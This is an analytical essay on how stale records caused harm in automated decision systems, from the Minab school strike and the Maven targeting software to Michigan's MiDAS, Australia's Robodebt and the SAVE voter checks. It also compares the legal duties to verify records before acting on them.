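The school building once belonged to the base, which is less than 100 yards away. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall went up between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016. The walls and separate entrances appear to have been finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website or similar online presence for years, according to the legal analysis site Just Security.

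At least one US analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, June). The tool was not linked to the official database behind US target lists, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

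That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, is meant to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. Both are now in use, and under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name places that US forces must not attack. One wrong label could therefore put a school on a target list and leave it off the no-strike list.

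The Minab record was stale, but no newer authoritative record had superseded it, because the 2019 remark had no authority over MIDB. A system that compared version numbers would therefore have treated the old entry as up to date. If the database dates a record from its last review, the later reviews may have made the error look more recently confirmed.

An expiry limit on the imagery might have worked better. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. But images from about 2019 would be newer than the walls and the football pitch, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than the commercial ones, or someone looked at signs of a school and didn't recognise them. A new image would have solved only the first problem.

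The Minab record was not unusually old for this system. Former intelligence officials told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, a similar effort covered several thousand outdated targets, and updating the critical ones took more than a year.

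### What Maven did and what staff expected it to do

Diplomatic talks had collapsed, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets before the attack on Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, did much of this work in the Maven Smart System.

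Maven, a Palantir program, combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and intelligence reports. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. It includes Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). People involved in the inquiry said that staff had taken hours to draw up lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but that before the Iran strikes Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

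The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, alongside many other potential targets, and was among those Maven recommended for the first day. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the military label originated in Maven. Maven may have ranked the site highly, because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, but any competent planner who believed the label could have done the same.

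How much Claude contributed is less clear. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They think the Minab compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if the software ranked sites that people had already listed. Neither shows that an AI model independently chose to attack a school.

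The inquiry officials criticized some people at Centcom for relying too much on Maven's AI. Some expected the system to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but the officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from. This is a clear and particularly dangerous example of automation bias, because a planner who believes the software has already checked for stale information will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the information is current.

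A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that military users often develop working assumptions about such tools that differ from the contract.

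If all of these accounts are accurate, no one had taken responsibility for checking that records were current, because the staff left it to the software and the supplier had never agreed to provide the check. Centcom could have discovered this before the war by entering a few records it knew were out of date and seeing whether Maven raised an alert. The contract might settle who was legally responsible, but a planner in Tampa couldn't tell from it what the software was checking.

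### Why several reviews missed the same error

People reviewed the target. The military's kill chain, the sequence from intelligence to missile launch, has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials familiar with the inquiry said confidence in the military label stayed high as the site moved through these stages.

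But reviewers who all rely on the same label and the same old image are no more independent than databases that copy each other, so a sixth review may add almost nothing to the first. A lawyer reviewing a target labeled as a naval facility can correctly conclude that attacking a naval facility is lawful without learning that the target is a school.

Albergotti describes another human review that normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and find changes. It is unknown whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure is weak because the software checks for changes only after someone suspects one, and reviewers who had only the outdated information had little reason to be suspicious. If the software checked every fixed target, the comparison would no longer depend on a reviewer's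 suspicion.

A commander can also start target vetting, which separately assesses whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Former officials said that it covers new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is, the two things that mattered most here. Vetting is optional under the doctrine, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did review targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Centcom started vetting. Even if it did, the vetting may have missed a remark in an unconnected tool.

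Centcom had also lost most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. After a misidentification led to a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut staff across several teams doing this work by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

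No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed this partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials don't know whether one would have exposed the error. But the team would have started by asking which civilians were nearby, which gives a reviewer a reason to search for schools. A reviewer who starts from an IRGC label may only confirm that the coordinates match it. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

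The original team would still have struggled with the pace. If planners had three days for 1,000 targets, ten people would each have had to review about 33 targets a day, and the one remaining person 333. Centcom would have needed either to delay some strikes or to concentrate its reviews on the riskiest sites, such as those in towns or with old imagery.

### Disagreement about responsibility

Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos for target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. That overestimates AI unless someone sets it up to search. In the tests described earlier, models often missed changes they could easily find when asked directly.

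His sources' account is still compatible with the complaint about overreliance, because people failed to correct the record over several years and other people then trusted a fast system that used it. In November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Software that works as programmed can still be a poor basis for a decision if nobody programmed it to check its inputs.

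Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, criticized the command, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. That shortage makes the call for more human review harder to meet.

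The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a more serious conclusion on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence, because the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. MIDB's known defects support the idea that the military as an institution was aware of the risk, but they don't show what any particular commander knew about Minab.

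The mission also found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described only a mislabelled facility. If the mission is right, the strike was based on both stale information about the building and unverified information about who was inside, and correcting the database would have fixed only the stale information.

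The US government has not accepted responsibility. According to WBOI, President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, and a preliminary Pentagon investigation later determined that the US was responsible. In June, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* recounts, Trump told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, came closer to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but that statement doesn't identify who made the error.

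The investigators submitted their report in April, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. As of 22 November, the military had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item based on reporting in *The Atlantic*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days won't start while the Pentagon considers the investigation unfinished.

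### Changes since the strike

Without waiting for publication, Centcom has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven and has tightened its own procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September. The table also includes the revised doctrine and the older plan to replace MIDB.

| Change | Link it addresses | Public evidence that it works |
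|---|---|---|
| Maven re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies | Detecting stale information | One anonymous person says it has caught some anomalies |
| Centcom uses more open-source information about civilian activity | Cross-checking with an independent source | No published results |
| Centcom has stronger procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets | Human recheck before a strike | No published results |
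| The revised doctrine tells commands to set guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for identifying targets | Deciding whether to strike | No published results, and target vetting is still optional |
| MARS is due to replace MIDB | Correcting the source record | The replacement is unfinished |

Automated re-review is the most direct response to what went wrong because it adds the check that some staff thought they already had. It can cover every target on a list of a thousand without a planner first suspecting an error. But "some anomalies" is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how many targets Maven examined, how many of its warnings were false and how many errors it missed. The military could find out by planting errors in a training list, such as schools and clinics with deliberately outdated military labels. If most warnings are false, reviewers may start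 dismissing them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

Open-source information would probably have helped at Minab, where the school was easy to find online. It would help less with a school that has no website or that a map places on the wrong street. A search that finds no civilians therefore doesn't confirm that a site's old label is still correct.

The stronger review procedures could fail in the same way as the old ones if reviewers still get the same evidence and only a few minutes for each target. Centcom also held a symposium on preventing civilian harm in October. Expert advice may improve its methods, but Centcom is still short nine reviewers for the daily work.

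Some defence officials and outside experts remain concerned that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly error. Earlier experience with Maven gives their concern some support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The study covered an older system in a different conflict, so it is weak evidence about the new checks, but it is a good reason not to assume that more AI makes targeting safer.

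Correcting the source record is still the weakest step. Maven can't change outdated information in the authoritative databases. There is a good argument for that restriction, since a system that could edit them might replace a correct label with a wrong one in every future plan. But it means a person has to enter each correction. If an analyst removes a mislabelled clinic from tomorrow's target list without updating MIDB, the next planner who uses the database will still find the clinic listed as a military site.

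## Decisions about people: duties to verify records before acting

Target vetting, which might have caught the Minab error, was optional, but the law sometimes requires a recheck when an agency or company acts on a record about an individual. The four laws below differ in who must start the recheck and whether any action is paused during it.

### What four laws require

| Law | Who starts the recheck | What must stop | For how long | Applies |
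|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act (US) | The agency | Cutting or refusing the benefit | Until the agency has verified the match and the time to reply has run out (30 days unless the programme sets another period) | Now |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The consumer | Nothing during the check | The credit bureau has 30 days to finish | Now |
| GDPR, Article 18 (EU) | The person the data describe | Most uses of the data except storage | Until the organisation has determined whether the data are accurate | Since May 2018 |
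| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | The organisation using the system | Usually no single decision, but all use of a system that appears to pose a risk | No set period | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Computer Matching Act, passed in 1988 and codified in section 552a of title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives the strongest protection of the four. It covers programmes in which agencies compare computer records, such as benefit claims and a payroll, to find people who may not be entitled to a payment. Before an agency cuts a benefit because of a match, it has to confirm the specific facts it relies on, send the person its findings and allow time to contest them. For income, those facts include the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when.

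The agency's data integrity board, which oversees its matching programmes, can waive the verification for some simple benefit data that it has good reason to trust, but it can't waive the notice. The agency can also act early if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a recheck starts only when a consumer disputes an entry. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* then requires the credit bureau to conduct a reasonable reinvestigation free of charge and, within 30 days of receiving the dispute, record the entry's current status or delete it. The bureau can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further information, and it must send the consumer written results within five business days of finishing.

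Lenders can still see a disputed entry during the reinvestigation, so one could refuse a mortgage on day 10 because of a debt the applicant paid off years ago. The bureau has to delete an entry it can't verify, so the consumer doesn't have to prove it wrong. But the reinvestigation does little if the bureau only asks the lender that supplied the entry and the lender looks at the same record.

Article 18 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to the hold on the bolt order. When someone contests the accuracy of their data, the organisation must restrict its use of the data while it checks. *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the organisation may store the data but needs the person's permission for most other actions, including deletion. It can still use the data without permission for legal claims, to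 protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests. A benefits agency might rely on that last exception. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The AI Act's duties concern whole systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

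Neither article requires anyone to recheck a particular decision before it takes effect, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a watchlist. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, credit scoring and hiring. The date for AI in certain regulated products is 2 August 2028.

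### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The system decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later reviewed both groups, except for cases people had already appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

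| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in the cases referred to them. The agency didn't assign cases at random, so the referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The cases also had only "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a careful investigation or a quick look at a screen.

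The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so flags that investigators looked at and dropped never entered the table. The 44% therefore isn't the share of wrong flags that investigators missed, and that share could have been much higher or lower.

The published error rates are consistent with investigators catching most of the computer's errors or only a minority of them. Suppose the computer referred 1,000 cases and 850 of the flags were wrong, in line with the 85% rate for the computer alone. If investigators dropped 732 of the wrong flags and kept all 150 correct ones, 118 of the remaining 268 findings would be wrong, or 44%, and investigators would have caught 86% of the errors. If only 500 of the flags were wrong and investigators again kept all the correct ones, the same 44% would mean that they had caught about 21%.

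A reversal also doesn't always mean the original suspicion was baseless. According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The error rate also changed as the review went on. The Associated Press (2017) reported a rate of 93% for the first 22,427 computer-only cases. If all of those were among the final 40,195, the rate for the rest was about 75%, so projecting the early figure onto the remaining cases would have overestimated the errors.

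The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement:

| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
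| Information arrived after the decision and stayed on file | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% |

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging the earnings over the whole quarter gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden wages in every week of the claim. An investigator who sees only the average can't detect the mistake, so someone has to get the weekly figures from the employer.

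That was often difficult even during the review. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Many employers didn't cooperate, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct. Reversing them was still reasonable, because the agency had no evidence about the weeks that mattered.

The 7.5% is about 515 cases in which the agency already had the missing information when the review began, but nobody had revisited the decision when that information arrived. A system could catch such cases by automatically reopening a decision whenever a new document is added to its file, much as a changed price puts the bolt order back on hold.

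Trained staff have had to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). That rule addresses the automation but not the averaging, which staff had also relied on. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them. This suggests that staff review left many mistakes, though it isn't the agency's overall error rate, because people don't appeal at random and hearings bring out new facts.

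### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia made a similar averaging error in its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and moved online in 2016. Welfare payments depended on a person's fortnightly income, while the tax office held annual totals. When the two didn't match, the welfare department suspected an overpayment.

Officers had previously investigated such mismatches, often by getting payroll records from the employer. Under the new scheme, the department instead wrote to the recipient to ask for an explanation. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips that could be several years old, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and calculated a debt. For example, a student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight of the year.

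The tax office's total could be correct and recent, so a freshness check would not have stopped this. The claim that mattered was "this person earned A$500 in this fortnight", and an annual total doesn't support it. Besides approving the computer's result, officers had obtained the missing fortnightly earnings. When the department removed that step, recipients had to obtain the figures themselves or accept the debt.

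In November 2019, with the government's consent, Australia's Federal Court declared one such debt invalid because averaged income couldn't establish that the money was owed. The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The American rule from 1988 requires an agency to confirm the periods in which a person had the income, which is the check that was missing. It doesn't apply in Australia and may not have covered Michigan's use of employers' wage reports, but it shows that the flaw in averaging was foreseeable decades earlier.

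### Voters flagged by SAVE

The US government built the SAVE system in the 1980s to check the immigration status of applicants for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security added Social Security data and let states check whole voter rolls at once. By January 2026, states had run 49.5 million registrations through it and the department had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators, as FactCheck.org reported in *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026).

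Some of SAVE's records were stale because they listed people as noncitizens who had since become citizens. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026) describes a list of 74 flagged voters in Boone County, Missouri. The second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff, whose initials were on the form. More than half of the flagged voters turned out to be citizens.

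The Texas Secretary of State checked more than 18 million voters against SAVE, flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens and sent their names to the counties in October 2025. Counties asked these voters for proof of citizenship and cancelled the registrations of those who didn't reply within 30 days.

The state hadn't first checked the names against records at its own driver's licence agency, which keeps copies of citizenship documents. The Texas Tribune reports that the state requested this check on 4 May 2026, about seven months later, and that the agency finished on 16 June. The check took 43 days and could have been run before the state sent the letters, which gave voters 30 days to respond. Officials then told counties to reinstate any citizens whose registrations they had cancelled.

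In September, the state announced that 578 of the 2,724 flagged people were citizens and that it had referred 117 others for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). So at least 21% of the flags were wrong. The other 2,029 people were in neither group, and the lack of confirmed citizenship doesn't show that they are noncitizens.

Earlier counts were far lower. Counties that answered The Texas Tribune had found at least 33 citizens on the list, and ProPublica's later reporting found at least 87. The number rose as people checked more records, so a low count soon after a system's launch is weak evidence that the system is accurate.

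SAVE received passport data for 506 of the 578 only after the first run, according to *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Running the names again just before cancelling might have cleared some of them, depending on when the data arrived. A paused purchase needs the same recheck before release.

Texas's elections director said that most of the SAVE data agreed with the licence agency's, which can be true despite the 21% figure. The 578 citizens are about 0.003% of the 18 million voters Texas checked. When a system searches that many people for something rare, it can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about many of the people it flags.

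States also differed in what happened before anyone had confirmed a voter's status. The table covers cases where officials had questioned a voter's citizenship, sometimes using other records as well as SAVE. The entries for Alaska, Utah and North Carolina come from Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

| State | What happened while the question was open |
|---|---|
| Missouri | The state told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote |
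| Texas | Many counties cancelled registrations after 30 days without a reply |
| Alaska | Officials marked more than 3,000 voters inactive, and some could cast only a ballot that counts after verification |
| Utah | Over 4,000 voters who didn't reply got ballots for federal races only |
| North Carolina | Citizens could still vote while officials resolved the queries |

North Carolina officials were right to delay removing people from the voter roll rather than delay their votes. But they sent nearly 1,400 letters two days before early voting began, and some recipients may have wrongly thought they couldn't vote. In Texas, La Nación reports that Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso kept all 165 to comply with a federal ban on systematic removals in the 90 days before an election. In Fort Bend County, nine citizens were off the roll during the March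 primary.

The Computer Matching Act's duty to verify records before acting was written for benefit programmes and doesn't clearly extend to voter rolls. A federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE database in June 2026 for violating privacy laws, but the Supreme Court voted six to three in September to suspend that ruling. KCUR's *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the expansion was lawful.

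### Rechecks that depend on the person affected

In Michigan, Australia and Texas, correcting an error largely depended on the affected person responding. Affected people often have the best evidence, such as old payslips or a naturalisation certificate, but many never respond, even when the decision is wrong.

In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7%, and left 62,784 unchallenged. The state later reversed about 70% of the unchallenged findings, so an agency that treated silence as agreement would have kept tens of thousands of findings it couldn't defend. In Utah, fewer than 2,000 of the more than 5,000 voters who got letters about their citizenship had replied by late October. Many were older people whose citizenship was unverified because they hadn't needed documents when they registered.

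A letter that gives the wrong reason can also make a useful reply almost impossible. Clerks in South Dakota told voters that they could vote only in federal races but gave the wrong reasons, and the state issued corrections in September after a lawsuit. A voter whose real problem was listing a post office box as an address might have gone looking for a birth certificate. The letter should name the doubtful fact, the record it came from and the record's date, and say what evidence will settle the question. People who complain may still have to persist, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada.

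In purchasing, a parts company that skips a review pays for the wrong bolts itself, but when an agency skips one, it saves staff time and someone else may lose an income or a vote. The rule d × p × L > C gives a sensible answer only if L includes that person's loss, so an agency that counts only its own budget will check too little. This is a good reason to require the agency by law to start the recheck, as the Computer Matching Act does.

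### What carries over to AI models

These were mostly rule-based systems. Robodebt used a formula, SAVE matches a person's details against government records, and MiDAS applied programmed rules to wage reports. Their error rates don't predict how often a language model would wrongly accuse someone of fraud.

An AI agent that receives a quarterly wage total can still make the same mistake as MiDAS, and an investigator who gets only the agent's summary will have the same difficulty finding that mistake. Replacing the software also wouldn't change a procedure that treats silence as an admission. If agents flag more people than staff can check, reviewer fatigue could make human review even weaker.

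Errors could be harder to trace when agencies replace fixed rules with AI models. A formula makes the same mistake in every similar case, so once Michigan knew that averaging was unsound, it could look for the findings that depended on it. A language model may treat two nearly identical claims differently, and its written explanation may not show what it relied on. An agency would have little chance of finding everyone affected by an error unless it stored the records used in each decision.

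On the other hand, a model can read documents that a simple matching program can't use. It might have found the note of a naturalisation ceremony on the Boone County form, though the tests described earlier suggest that someone would have had to tell it to look.

The legal protection may also depend on the technology. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26, although the GDPR would still apply. The Computer Matching Act has no such limit. An agency that used an AI agent to cut benefits after a covered match would still have to verify the facts first. The Act doesn't state that a person must do this, so the agency might argue that the agent's own check is enough. That argument would be weak if the agent had only reread the same wage record, and much stronger if it had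 obtained the weekly payroll from the employer.
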